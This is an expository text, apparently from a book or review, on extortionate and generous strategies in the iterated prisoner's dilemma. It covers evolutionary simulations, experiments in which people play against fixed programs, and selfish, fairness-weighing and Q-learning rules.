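Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them. An extortionate host plays only against microbes, so its success does not bring it more extortionate partners. But once its partners cooperate fully, the host could earn more for a while by always defecting. If hosts do this, the microbes no longer benefit from cooperating. Extortion therefore lasts only if hosts change slowly.

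Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 80 hosts, each with its own 25 microbes. Hosts and microbes all started as unconditional cooperators. When both species evolved at the same pace, both ended up defecting. When the microbes evolved 500 times as fast, they first gained by cooperating less. The hosts then evolved extortionate strategies that made it worthwhile for the microbes to cooperate again, and the hosts eventually took more than 90 percent of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. It is the population version of the contest to commit, in which the player who refuses to adapt gets the better terms. These were two typical runs at two very different settings, so we cannot infer from them how much faster one side must evolve for extortion to emerge.

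How players revise their strategies also matters when they interact only with neighbours. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies five strategies on networks: extortion, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, always-cooperate and always-defect. Extortion and unconditional cooperation both died out when players imitated their neighbours. Under myopic updating, in which a player switches to a strategy that would do better against its current neighbours, all five could survive together if the temptation to defect was large or some players had many more neighbours than others. This makes sense because imitation surrounds a successful extortioner with copies of itself, whereas a myopic neighbour may do better by cooperating with the extortioner.

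### How much generosity selection allows

Stewart and Plotkin asked which zero-determinant strategies can hold a population of N players. A single neutral mutant takes over such a population with probability 1/N. They call a strategy robust if no mutant has a better chance than that. When payoffs have only a weak effect on whom players copy, a generous strategy is robust if its χ, the ratio of its loss to its partner's, is above 1 and at most

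(2N − 1)/(N + 1).

For two players the limit is 1, so no generous strategy qualifies. The limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows.

The 2 comes from the case of a large population, where Stewart and Plotkin's criterion amounts to comparing payoffs when mutants make up one third of the population. Suppose a mutant falls short of R by an amount L when it meets a generous player, who falls short by χL. The most threatening mutant gets the full R against other mutants. It meets generous players two thirds of the time, so its average loss is 2L/3. A generous player meets mutants one third of the time, so its average loss is χL/3. The generous player therefore falls behind if χ is greater than 2. The strategy in the table, with χ exactly 2, is slightly too generous for any finite population.

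Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, in any population of more than two players, selection favours replacing any zero-determinant strategy whose baseline is below R with a robust generous one. They started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant mutants. The average baseline rose from P toward R.

The result held when mutants could use any memory-one strategy. Except in very small populations, players spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. This multiple measures how strongly selection favours those strategies, but their share of the total time is much less impressive because they make up only a small part of the range of possible strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund had found that selection disfavours zero-determinant strategies as a class in larger populations.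 The two findings are compatible because that class also includes extortioners and equalizers, which do badly.

The evidence that generosity beats win-stay-lose-shift is more mixed. Selection also strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay-lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours over win-stay-lose-shift in a finite population, and generous zero-determinant strategies outperformed it in some simulations, especially when mutation was frequent. But the most successful strategy depended on population size, mutation rate and the other strategies available. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund judged the two kinds of strategy about equally successful.

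### Which strategies protect cooperation

Generosity can protect cooperation, but so can strategies that never forgive. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Ethan Akin identified exactly which memory-one strategies give a partner no reason to abandon mutual cooperation. He calls a strategy "good" if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and no partner can average R (the payoff for mutual cooperation) or more against it unless both players average exactly R.

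With the usual payoffs, a strategy with p1 = 1 is good when

p3 < 1.5(1 − p2) and p4 < 1 − p2.

The proof uses Akin's lemma, which for p1 = 1 becomes

(1 − p2)v2 = p3v3 + p4v4.

The partner's score exceeds 3 by 2v2 − 3v3 − 2v4. Multiplying this by 1 − p2 and substituting for v2 gives

[2p3 − 3(1 − p2)]v3 + 2[p4 − (1 − p2)]v4.

Both brackets are negative for a good strategy, so the partner scores less than 3 unless v3 and v4 are both zero. If they are both zero, v2 is zero as well, and the players cooperate in essentially every round.

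Tit-for-tat is good, and so is the generous strategy in the table. Grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), is also good, although it never forgives. Generous tit-for-tat is good as long as it forgives less than a third of defections. If it forgives exactly a third of them, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3, while the generous player averages about 2.17.

Win-stay-lose-shift narrowly fails to be a good strategy with the usual payoffs. A constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it and averages 3, while win-stay-lose-shift averages 0.5. The strategy is good when T − R is smaller than R − P. Stewart and Plotkin use payoffs that meet this condition, so they count it among the good strategies.

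### Partners and rivals

Akin's good strategies belong to a broader class that game theorists call partners. A partner strategy cooperates fully with its own kind and gives the other player less than R if that player does not cooperate fully. A rival strategy never lets the other player finish ahead. Always-defect and extortion are rivals. Always-cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival, because it never punishes defection and a player who defects against it will outscore it.

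When a game may end after any round, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a rival must never cooperate first. If a rival did, the other player might defect in that round and the game might then end. A partner must also never defect first.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, observe that partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches. Partners do worse in short games, because they have little time to recover from being exploited in the first round and the promise of later cooperation is worth less. A high benefit from cooperation favours partners, because they earn more from meeting each other. Selection therefore favours niceness when populations are large, relationships are long and cooperation is productive.

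A longer memory partly removes the need to choose between being a partner and being a rival. Tit-for-tat is both in an endless game without mistakes, but when players make mistakes, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players breaks down. Murase and Baek searched exhaustively through strategies with longer memories and found some, called friendly rivals, that combine both roles. They named one CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. "Accept" means accepting punishment after one's own mistake. CAPRI performed well in evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions.

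A designed strategy that does well may still be unlikely to evolve. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) simulated evolution in populations with and without separate groups. No memory-one strategy is a friendly rival, but with longer memories, dividing the population into groups promoted both partnership and rivalry. A likely reason is that players gain by not falling behind the few others in their own group, while groups whose members cooperate earn more than other groups.

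### When the payoffs evolve too

The results so far assume that the payoffs stay fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let players' payoffs mutate along with their strategies. They used the donation game and assumed that cooperation with larger benefits also costs more. In their main example, b starts at 3 and c at 1, and the two change together according to

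b = 1.25c + 1.75.

At first, most players cooperate with each other and earn the benefit of cooperation minus its cost, b − c. Mutants with higher stakes earn more, so they spread. For example, if raising c from 1 to 5 raises b from 3 to 8, the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. But the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6, and this ratio determines how many cooperative strategies can resist invasion.

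Stewart and Plotkin's formulas imply that, under strong selection and at a ratio of 3, about 71 percent of the strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation are robust, compared with 13 percent of those that always defect after mutual defection. As the stakes grow, the ratio approaches 1.25, at which these shares are about 10 and 37 percent.

Cooperation collapsed in the simulations, and defectors took over. Average payoffs often fell even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rose. Each change in the stakes benefited the cooperators who adopted it, but together the changes removed the conditions that had kept defectors out.

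In a further version, mutations could let a cooperator who meets a defector recover a share α of the benefit it would have received from mutual cooperation. After selection destroyed mutual cooperation, α rose until it exceeded c/b. Cooperating then became the better reply to a defector, which turned the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game. Players eventually reached a different fair outcome, taking turns so that one cooperated while the other defected. At the highest value, α = 1, turn-taking gives each player an average payoff of b − c/2, more than the b − c from steady cooperation.

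The collapse also depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation stayed stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, because cooperators then gained by lowering both, which raised the ratio of benefit to cost. It also increased when players could set the benefits their opponents received. Stewart and Plotkin suggest that the trade-off that leads to collapse occurs in nature. Some marine bacteria share molecules that collect iron, and mutations that help a bacterium take up more of the iron also raise its metabolic costs.

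### Recognising one's own kind

An extortioner could avoid its main weakness by cooperating with copies of itself. With the payoffs in the first table, it would earn 3 against a copy, 3.73 against an unconditional cooperator and 1 against a defector. It could displace both cooperators and defectors, and it would beat the generous strategy once it made up more than a third of the population.

Adami and Hintze gave their equalizer a tag that its copies could recognise. It could then drive out defectors if it made up more than 20 percent of the population at the start. If the defectors could also recognise and cooperate with each other, the equalizer needed more than 69 percent. Other players might also copy its tag. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

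Players without visible tags can still recognise each other by their opening moves. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that such signals, which they call handshakes, can evolve without being designed. They took 164 strategies, many with long memories, and set every pair against each other in populations of 2 to 14. Players reproduced in proportion to their scores in 200-round matches until only one strategy remained.

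The best invaders fit Axelrod's advice fairly well: they were generally cooperative, never defected first, and retaliated against players who did. Several came from machine training that rewarded high total scores. Zero-determinant strategies were poor at both invading and resisting invasion in populations of more than two. The strategies that resisted invasion best used handshakes.

Knight and colleagues also trained three finite automata to take over a population from a starting share of one half. Two of them developed handshakes. One of these two opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, and cooperates after that only if its opponent has done the same. Only one other strategy managed to establish cooperation with it, after about 20 rounds.

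With the usual payoffs, two copies of the automaton lose only 2 of the 600 points each could have earned in a 200-round match by using this handshake. If the automaton keeps defecting after a failed handshake, a tit-for-tat newcomer averages about 1.02 points per round against it. In a population of 14, the established players average about 2.84, so the newcomer is at a severe disadvantage even though it never defects first.

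A handshake therefore prevents one kind of neutral drift. A mutant who always cooperates is neutral among generous players and would take over a population of 14 such players with a probability of about 7 percent, but it is far from neutral among players who demand a handshake. Drift can still continue through mutants who perform the handshake and then cooperate unconditionally, because they remain neutral.

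These results count against the premise that selection favours niceness. The two automata with handshakes defect within the first three rounds, even against players who have only cooperated, and they refuse to cooperate with most outsiders. Yet their populations are almost fully cooperative, so we can infer little from a high cooperation rate within a population about how its members would treat outsiders.

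Knight and colleagues trained their third automaton with random errors in 1% of moves, and it developed no handshake. It can establish cooperation with any strategy and tolerates a few defections before defecting for the rest of the match. Errors may make handshakes less useful because one wrong move can stop a player from recognising its own kind. However, this automaton was also trained for a smaller population than the other two, so errors may not be the only reason for the difference.

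## Experiments with people facing extortionate programs

A naive learner gives in to a fixed extortioner, but a player who hopes for better terms has a reason to refuse. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) tested how people respond by pairing students with computer programs that never changed their strategy.

### Four programs and sixty students

The 60 subjects were first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four zero-determinant programs. They knew they would play many rounds, but not how many, and nobody told them that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, so each point in the usual game was worth ten cents.

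The strong extortioner kept its gain over P at three times the student's. The strongly generous program lost three times as much as the student, relative to mutual cooperation. The mild versions used a factor of 1.5. The table gives each program's response probabilities, its long-run score against a full cooperator, and its actual average score.

| Program | Students | (CC, CD, DC, DD) | Score against a full cooperator | Actual score |
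|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0) | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154) | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) | 3 | 2.37 |

A student who wanted as much money as possible should have cooperated in every round, whichever program they faced. If students had done this, the extortioners would have earned the most of the programs. Instead they earned the least, and the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than they did. The extortioners still outscored the students they played. Based on the students' total pay, students averaged about 1.28 a round against the strong extortioner and about 2.80 against the strongly generous program.

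Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the extortioners and 68 percent with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. When students cooperated ten percentage points less with the strong extortioner, their earnings fell by about 0.11 a round and the program's by about 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this ratio, about 2.6 to 1, is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish others.

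### Fairness or a habit of reciprocating

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed these data to test whether the students were simply learning to earn more. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3 percent of the time with both strong programs. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4 percent of the time with the generous program but only 33.3 percent with the extortionate one.

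With either program, a student who raised the program's score by one point also gained a third of a point. McAvoy and colleagues therefore expected students who cared only about money to learn to cooperate equally with both. If anything, students had more to gain from cooperating with the extortioner, since over a long game, switching from constant defection to full cooperation raised a student's score by 0.91 against the strong extortioner and by 0.77 against the strongly generous program.

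McAvoy and colleagues attribute the difference to a concern for fairness. Full cooperation leads to equal scores with a generous program and very unequal scores with an extortioner. In a questionnaire, over half of the students also said that equality had affected their decisions. The gap in cooperation was smaller with the mild programs, which made less difference to fairness. Students cooperated 39.5 percent of the time with the mild extortioner and 64.8 percent with the mild generous program, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

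A simple habit of reciprocating could explain much of the same pattern. Across all four programs, students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 percent after it defected. In a long game, a player who followed only these two percentages, without comparing scores, would cooperate in about 33 percent of rounds with the strong extortioner and 65 percent with the strongly generous program. These fixed rates would not raise cooperation to 85 percent, so the students facing the generous program probably learned something as well.

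Cooperation was also easier to learn against the generous program. The extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so a student has to cooperate first and earn nothing in that round. Even then, the extortioner cooperates in the next round only 54 percent of the time. The generous program cooperates in the first round and after 36 percent of mutual defections.

de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, tested whether an extortioner could win people over with a friendly manner. Their 321 online participants played 20 rounds against one of the two strong programs, which they believed to be another person. The opponent appeared as an animated face. In one version, it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. In the other, it showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after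 mutual cooperation.

Participants again cooperated far more with the generous program, especially when its face was friendly. The extortioner's expressions made no difference. Participants thought its friendly expressions were less genuine than the generous program's. The program's strategy affected cooperation mostly by changing how likely participants thought the program was to cooperate next.

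### Longer games against a known machine

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) kept the two strong programs from the 2014 experiment but had some subjects play at least 500 rounds instead of 60. They also told half of the subjects that they were facing a fixed computer program. They divided their 256 subjects, students in Hangzhou, equally among the eight combinations of program, length and information.

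| | Told about the program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference in the programs' scores | Generous program scored more |
| **500 rounds** | Extortioner scored more | Generous program scored more |

The extortioner outscored the generous program only when subjects had 500 rounds and knew they faced a program. It then averaged 2.94 a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Subjects cooperated with the two programs about equally often, 68 and 65 percent of the time. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than steady mutual cooperation would have given it.

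Subjects who knew that they faced a computer cooperated equally with both programs in the 500-round games, but cooperated more with the generous program in the 60-round games. McAvoy and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they cite this study as evidence that people who know this cooperate equally with both.

The generous program scored about as much here as it had in Germany, 2.26 compared with 2.37. Nearly all the difference between the two results came from the extortioner, which scored 2.94 here and 1.92 in Germany. A generous program bears most of the loss when people defect on it in a third of rounds, so it scores well below 3 even against fairly cooperative opponents.

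### When refusing makes sense

A longer game gives people more time to learn that cooperating earns them more, but it also gives them more to gain by changing their opponent's behaviour. Suppose a victim of the strong extortioner defects until it agrees to a fair split, and that all rounds count equally. The victim earns more this way than by giving in at once if the extortioner gives way within 32 rounds in a 60-round game, or within 272 rounds in a 500-round game.

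This may explain why 500 rounds had opposite effects on the two groups. Subjects who knew they faced a program became more cooperative with the extortioner over time. Those who didn't know became less cooperative, as we would expect if they were holding out for better terms or had become angrier.

Telling subjects about the program could have changed their behaviour in two ways. People may resent unfair treatment less when it comes from a machine. They may also realise that they have nothing to gain by refusing to give in, because the program's strategy is fixed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond similarly to a human with a fixed strategy. Testing this could separate the two explanations. People who refuse in order to get better terms should give in to such a human too, but people who refuse because they feel cheated should keep refusing.

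People could never get better terms by resisting these fixed programs, but the right kind of resistance can get them from the adapting extortioners that Chen and Fu studied. How much sense it makes to resist therefore depends on whether real extortioners adapt.

### Human extortioners who would not back down

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski had 102 students in Kiel play 49 rounds in pairs with the 2014 payoffs. In 15 pairs, neither player had a reason to outscore the other. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than their partner. In another 18, either player could win the bonus. The bonus was large, since 49 rounds of mutual cooperation paid each player only €14.70.

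Players cooperated in 55 percent of rounds without the bonus and 35 percent with it. In the pairs where only one player could win the bonus, ten of the 18 eligible players achieved the required lead. Becks and Milinski then picked out players whose results resembled extortion, meaning that they finished at least 10 percent ahead and their partners did not earn less by cooperating more. The partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds, and most of them became less cooperative when only one player could win the bonus.

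These extortioners earned less from the game than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only because of the €10. Their partners' resistance made extortion unprofitable within the game, but the extortioners did not stop while the bonus gave them a reason to continue. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour was not strict extortion. They describe extortion and generosity as a spectrum in their data, and some extortioners scored less than their partners when cooperation was low.

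Extortion also affected whether people wanted to play together again. Participants rated their willingness on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). The generous players' partners averaged 2.0. When only one player could win the bonus, the extortioners' partners averaged 5.1. The extortioners were happy to play again, averaging 2.75.

### When refusing costs more

In the ordinary game, a player who refuses to be extorted can still earn P, the payoff for mutual defection. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) removed that protection in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. One central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third partner waited and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the central player could replace one of the active partners with the waiting one.

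The researchers classed players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 percent less than their partners but still left the more cooperative partner better off than the less cooperative one. Thirteen of the 29 central players who could replace a partner met this definition, compared with one of the 17 who could not. The 13 extortioners averaged 2.71 points per interaction and their partners 1.61. The extortioners therefore gained about 2.8 times as much over P as their partners did, close to the strong extortioner's ratio of 3 to 1. The few partners who resisted usually lost their places quickly, and many replaced partners said afterwards that they regretted their early moves.

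Central players who did not extort averaged 2.21, but we cannot take the half-point difference as the benefit of extortion. The definition of extortion depends partly on how much the partners cooperated, so players with compliant partners were more likely to meet it. Comparing all the groups, whether or not the central player extorted, avoids this problem. The power to replace partners raised the central players' average from 2.07 to 2.43, while the partners' average hardly changed. Even so, 16 of the 29 central players with this power did not extort.

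Extortion can also succeed when victims can see an extortioner's whole record. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a trust game in which only the trustee can gain by defecting on a cooperator. The truster does best by cooperating if the trustee cooperates at least a quarter of the time. Subjects met a new partner every round. Some trusters saw only the trustee's last move, while others saw how often the trustee had cooperated so far.

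When trusters could see the record, 34 percent of trustees averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. This share rose to 59 percent when subjects submitted a strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. No trustee averaged more than that payoff when trusters saw only the last move. With a record, trusters can accept someone who cooperates three quarters of the time and still refuse someone who never does, but they can't tell the two apart after seeing a single defection.

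The researchers could classify some trusters' strategies from the record. None of these trusters insisted on full cooperation, and about a fifth accepted trustees who cooperated only a quarter of the time. D'Arcangelo and colleagues contrast this with the ultimatum game, in which people reject unfair offers more often. But trusters who refused would face someone else in the next round, so they could not win better terms for themselves.

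### Voting for an extortioner

People may also choose others to extort for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) models climate negotiations with a game in which a group must raise a target sum over ten rounds. Each player starts with €40, and the target is half of the group's money. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps whatever they have not contributed. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they lose it all.

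Some groups had six players and some had eighteen. Others had six "countries" of three people, each with a representative who contributed on their behalf. The computer picked the first representatives at random, and the countries held elections before the second and third games. After the first game, voters tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less. After the second, candidates who promised to contribute less than their share did better than others.

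Milinski and colleagues classed players who contributed less than half their money as selfish. Over the three games, these players did not significantly raise their contributions, but the others did. Among the 15 groups with representatives, the fair representatives made up the whole shortfall in four groups in the first game and ten in the third. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they earned more, got others to make up the difference and behaved consistently. This definition is looser than the one for the prisoner's dilemma.

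The victims had much more to lose by refusing here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose three of six players contribute €16 each, so the other three must contribute €24 each to reach the €120 target, which leaves them with €16 each. If those three contribute nothing instead, the group fails and each expects to keep only €4, a loss of three quarters. A victim of the three-to-one extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma loses slightly less than half by refusing. Yet even with high stakes, fair players in groups of 18 showed no significant tendency to make up for what the selfish ones held back.

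## Learners that pursue their own payoff, and learners that also weigh fairness

The extortionate programs in these experiments never changed their strategies, so only the people playing against them could learn. When both players adapt, each one's learning changes what the other can gain by cooperating. Two players who pursue only their own payoff then usually end up in mutual defection, even if neither is an extortioner.

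### How a naive learner updates

McAvoy and colleagues simulated a version of the naive learner that they call selfish learning. Both players use memory-one strategies, and each learning step works as follows.

1. The simulation picks one of the two players at random.
2. That player considers a nearby strategy, in which each probability of cooperating differs from the current one by at most 0.1.
3. It works out what the new strategy would earn in a long repeated game against the other player's current strategy.
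4. It switches if the new strategy would earn more, and otherwise keeps the old one.

Other naive learners calculate the slope of their payoff and change their strategy in the direction that raises the payoff, instead of trying random changes. Either method works against a partner whose strategy is fixed, but when both players learn, the comparison in step 3 goes out of date as soon as the other player changes strategy.

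Suppose, with the usual payoffs, that X always cooperates and Y uses tit-for-tat, so both earn 3. Y can raise its payoff to 5 by always defecting, which leaves X with 0. X can then raise its own payoff to 1 by always defecting too. Each player improved its own payoff when it changed strategy, but both end up earning 1 instead of 3.

### Why defection is easy to reach and hard to leave

McAvoy and colleagues mainly used the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Suppose Y responds only to X's last move, cooperating with probability y after X cooperates and z after X defects. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds, its average payoff is

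2z + x[2(y − z) − 1].

X gains by cooperating more only if y − z is greater than 1/2. If we draw y and z uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. Otherwise, X learns to defect. Once X defects regardless of what Y does, Y has no reason to cooperate either.

Now suppose both players always defect, and X considers cooperating after mutual defection with a small probability. Each time it does so, it loses 1. If Y responds by cooperating once with probability r, X gets back 2r on average. The slope of X's payoff is therefore

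2r − 1.

An unconditional defector has r = 0, so the slope is −1 and X keeps defecting. X would start to cooperate if r rose above 1/2, or above 1/4 with the usual payoffs. But Y never uses the response that r describes while X defects, so the slope of Y's payoff with respect to r is zero and Y has no reason to raise it.

In the simulations, pairs of selfish learners who started by always defecting kept defecting at every ratio of benefit to cost. McAvoy and colleagues also started 100,000 pairs with random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had accepted a change of strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6 percent ended in mutual cooperation. Fewer settled on taking turns, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. Selfish learners cooperated reliably only when the benefit of cooperation was much larger.

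### A rule that weighs fairness

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning, which changes only step 4. The player looks at the gap between the two players' current payoffs and calculates

ω = exp(−gap²/2σ²),

where σ sets how much inequality it tolerates. With probability ω, it accepts the new strategy if that would raise the players' joint payoff. Otherwise, it accepts the new strategy if that would narrow the gap. It never asks whether a change would raise its own payoff.

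For the donation game, σ was 0.1. When the two payoffs are equal, the player considers only the joint payoff. When they differ by 0.1, it does so 61 percent of the time. When they differ by 0.3, it tries to narrow the gap 99 percent of the time.

Suppose a player with this rule faces a selfish learner and both always defect. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-weighing player looks for a higher joint payoff. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it starts to cooperate occasionally. Once it cooperates in a tenth of rounds, it averages −0.1 and its partner averages 0.2. The gap is now 0.3, so the player mostly looks for ways to narrow it, such as cooperating less with a defector.

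While the player goes back and forth like this, its responses to a cooperating partner can drift too, because each new strategy can alter all the probabilities at once and the partner, still defecting, never triggers those responses. Eventually they may reward cooperation enough for the selfish partner to gain by trying it. More cooperation by both players then raises the joint payoff and can keep the payoff gap small. Two selfish learners can't leave mutual defection this way because neither accepts any change, so their unused responses don't change.

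The fairness-weighing learner earns less than zero for a while, but both learners end up better off. When one learner weighed fairness and the other was selfish, more than 99 percent of pairs starting from random strategies came close to full cooperation and equal payoffs.

Neither aim is enough by itself. A player that only tries to raise the joint payoff tends to become an unconditional cooperator, and its selfish partner exploits it. A player that only tries to narrow the payoff gap stops changing once the payoffs are equal, even if both are low. McAvoy and colleagues also combined fairness with the player's own payoff, but this did about as badly as selfish learning, because at mutual defection the payoffs are already equal and neither player can raise its own by acting alone.

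A player can use much the same method to get an unfair share. McAvoy and colleagues tested a rule under which a player tries to earn twice as much as its partner and, once it earns at least that much, tries to raise their joint payoff. Against a selfish learner, the player averaged 1.18 and the learner 0.59, close to the maximum of 1.2 and 0.6 possible at that ratio. Selfish learners are therefore easy to lead to an efficient outcome, but the other player's aims determine how fair it is.

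### When the rules themselves compete

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete in a large population. Each player used one rule to learn with a fixed partner. Rules that earned more became more common, following the replicator equation. Which rule won depended on how many learning steps the players had taken before their payoffs counted.

| Learning steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
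| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule starts out common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 | The fairness-weighing rule takes over |

At first, a fairness-weighing player loses payoff by cooperating with a partner that doesn't cooperate in return. Later, pairs of selfish learners mostly remain at an average of about 0.06, while pairs with at least one fairness-weighing player average close to 1. The fairness-weighing rule can then spread even if only one player in a thousand starts with it, although it never outscores a selfish partner. Generous strategies can similarly take over a population of extortioners without outscoring any of them.

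At each of the 60 steps, a player compares two strategies by what they would earn over a long repeated game, so a step is not a single round of play. The number of steps also depends on the payoffs and on how large a change each step allows, so we can't use it to predict how long people or programs would need. But it suggests that players have little reason to weigh fairness if their success is judged early.

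### Games where selfish learners do well

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the simulations with other payoffs. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, but it is risky. In a snowdrift game, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who defects. In the hero game, the players do best by making different moves, but each would rather be the one who cooperates. The percentages give the share of runs that ended close to an efficient or a fair outcome.

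| Game | T, R, P, S | Efficient: two selfish learners | Efficient: one weighs fairness | Fair: two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, costly to cooperate alone | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, best to take turns | 9, 3, 0, −1 | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 63% | 90% | over 99% |
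| Stag hunt, costly to cooperate alone | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% | 27% |
| Snowdrift, best to take turns | 9, 3, −1, 0 | over 99% | over 99% | 22% |
| Hero game | 2, 1, 0, 3 | over 99% | over 99% | 32% |

Selfish learners nearly always reached fair outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, but only because mutual defection gives both players the same low payoff. When one player also weighed fairness, more than 99 percent of runs ended fairly in every game.

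The rule does worst when cooperating alone lowers the joint payoff. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, two defectors earn 6 between them, but only 5 if one of them cooperates. A fairness-weighing player therefore has no reason to cooperate alone, and even two such players can get stuck in mutual defection.

In the last two games, selfish learners reach efficient but usually unequal outcomes. In the snowdrift game, for example, one player may cooperate in every round while the other always defects. A player that also weighs fairness gets the pair to take turns instead, but this hardly changes the average payoff. Under the replicator equation, a rule's success depends only on its average payoff, so the two rules do about equally well in the long run. Selfish learning does better at first because selfish pairs settle more quickly. Selection therefore doesn't remove inequality in these games, even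 when a simple rule could.

### What the fairness-weighing rule has to know

To use the fairness-weighing rule, a player has to judge how a new strategy would affect its partner's payoff as well as its own. McAvoy and colleagues point out that the player doesn't need to know the partner's exact strategy, only whether a change would raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap between the two payoffs. This is still hard to judge when the partner's payoffs are private. A partner that reports its own payoffs would also have a reason to understate them, because the rule would then shift the outcome in its favour.

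Weighing fairness also requires that the players' payoffs be comparable. If we double all of Y's payoffs, Y's own choices stay the same, but "equal payoffs" now describes a different outcome. Selfish learning avoids this problem because each player compares only its own payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues tried a donation game in which X's cooperation gives Y 2, Y's cooperation gives X 5, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1. Full cooperation gives X 4 and Y 1. They changed the rule to measure fairness by how much the payoffs would differ if the two players swapped strategies. By this measure, the 4-to-1 split is fair because both players make the same sacrifice, and more than 99 percent of runs reached it. But if we measure fairness by each player's gain over P, the same split looks like extortion with a factor of 4. The revised rule also works only when each of X's moves has a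 counterpart among Y's.

The competition included only selfish learning and the fairness-weighing rule, so it didn't test whether the fairness-weighing rule would hold out against a rule that demands twice its partner's payoff.

### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Selfish learners in these simulations can evaluate a strategy before using it. Many learning programs have to find out what works by playing. Q-learning is a standard way to do this. For each situation and each possible move, the program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total payoff to come, with later rounds counting for less. A program that remembers only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma has eight Q-values, one for each of two moves after each of four outcomes. After every round, it adjusts the Q-value of the move it just made toward

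payoff received + δ × (highest Q-value in the new situation).

The learner usually makes the move with the higher Q-value, but sometimes explores by making the other one. It is still a naive learner, because it treats the other player as part of its environment.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had more trouble against other Q-learners, whose behaviour kept changing. Q-learners that remembered more rounds and explored for longer did best.

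Later researchers studied Q-learners that don't remember earlier rounds and so can't retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses a game in which two players each have two dollars and may put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally. In simulations, Q-learners cooperated over a wide range of settings when g was large, but they switched at random between cooperating and defecting.

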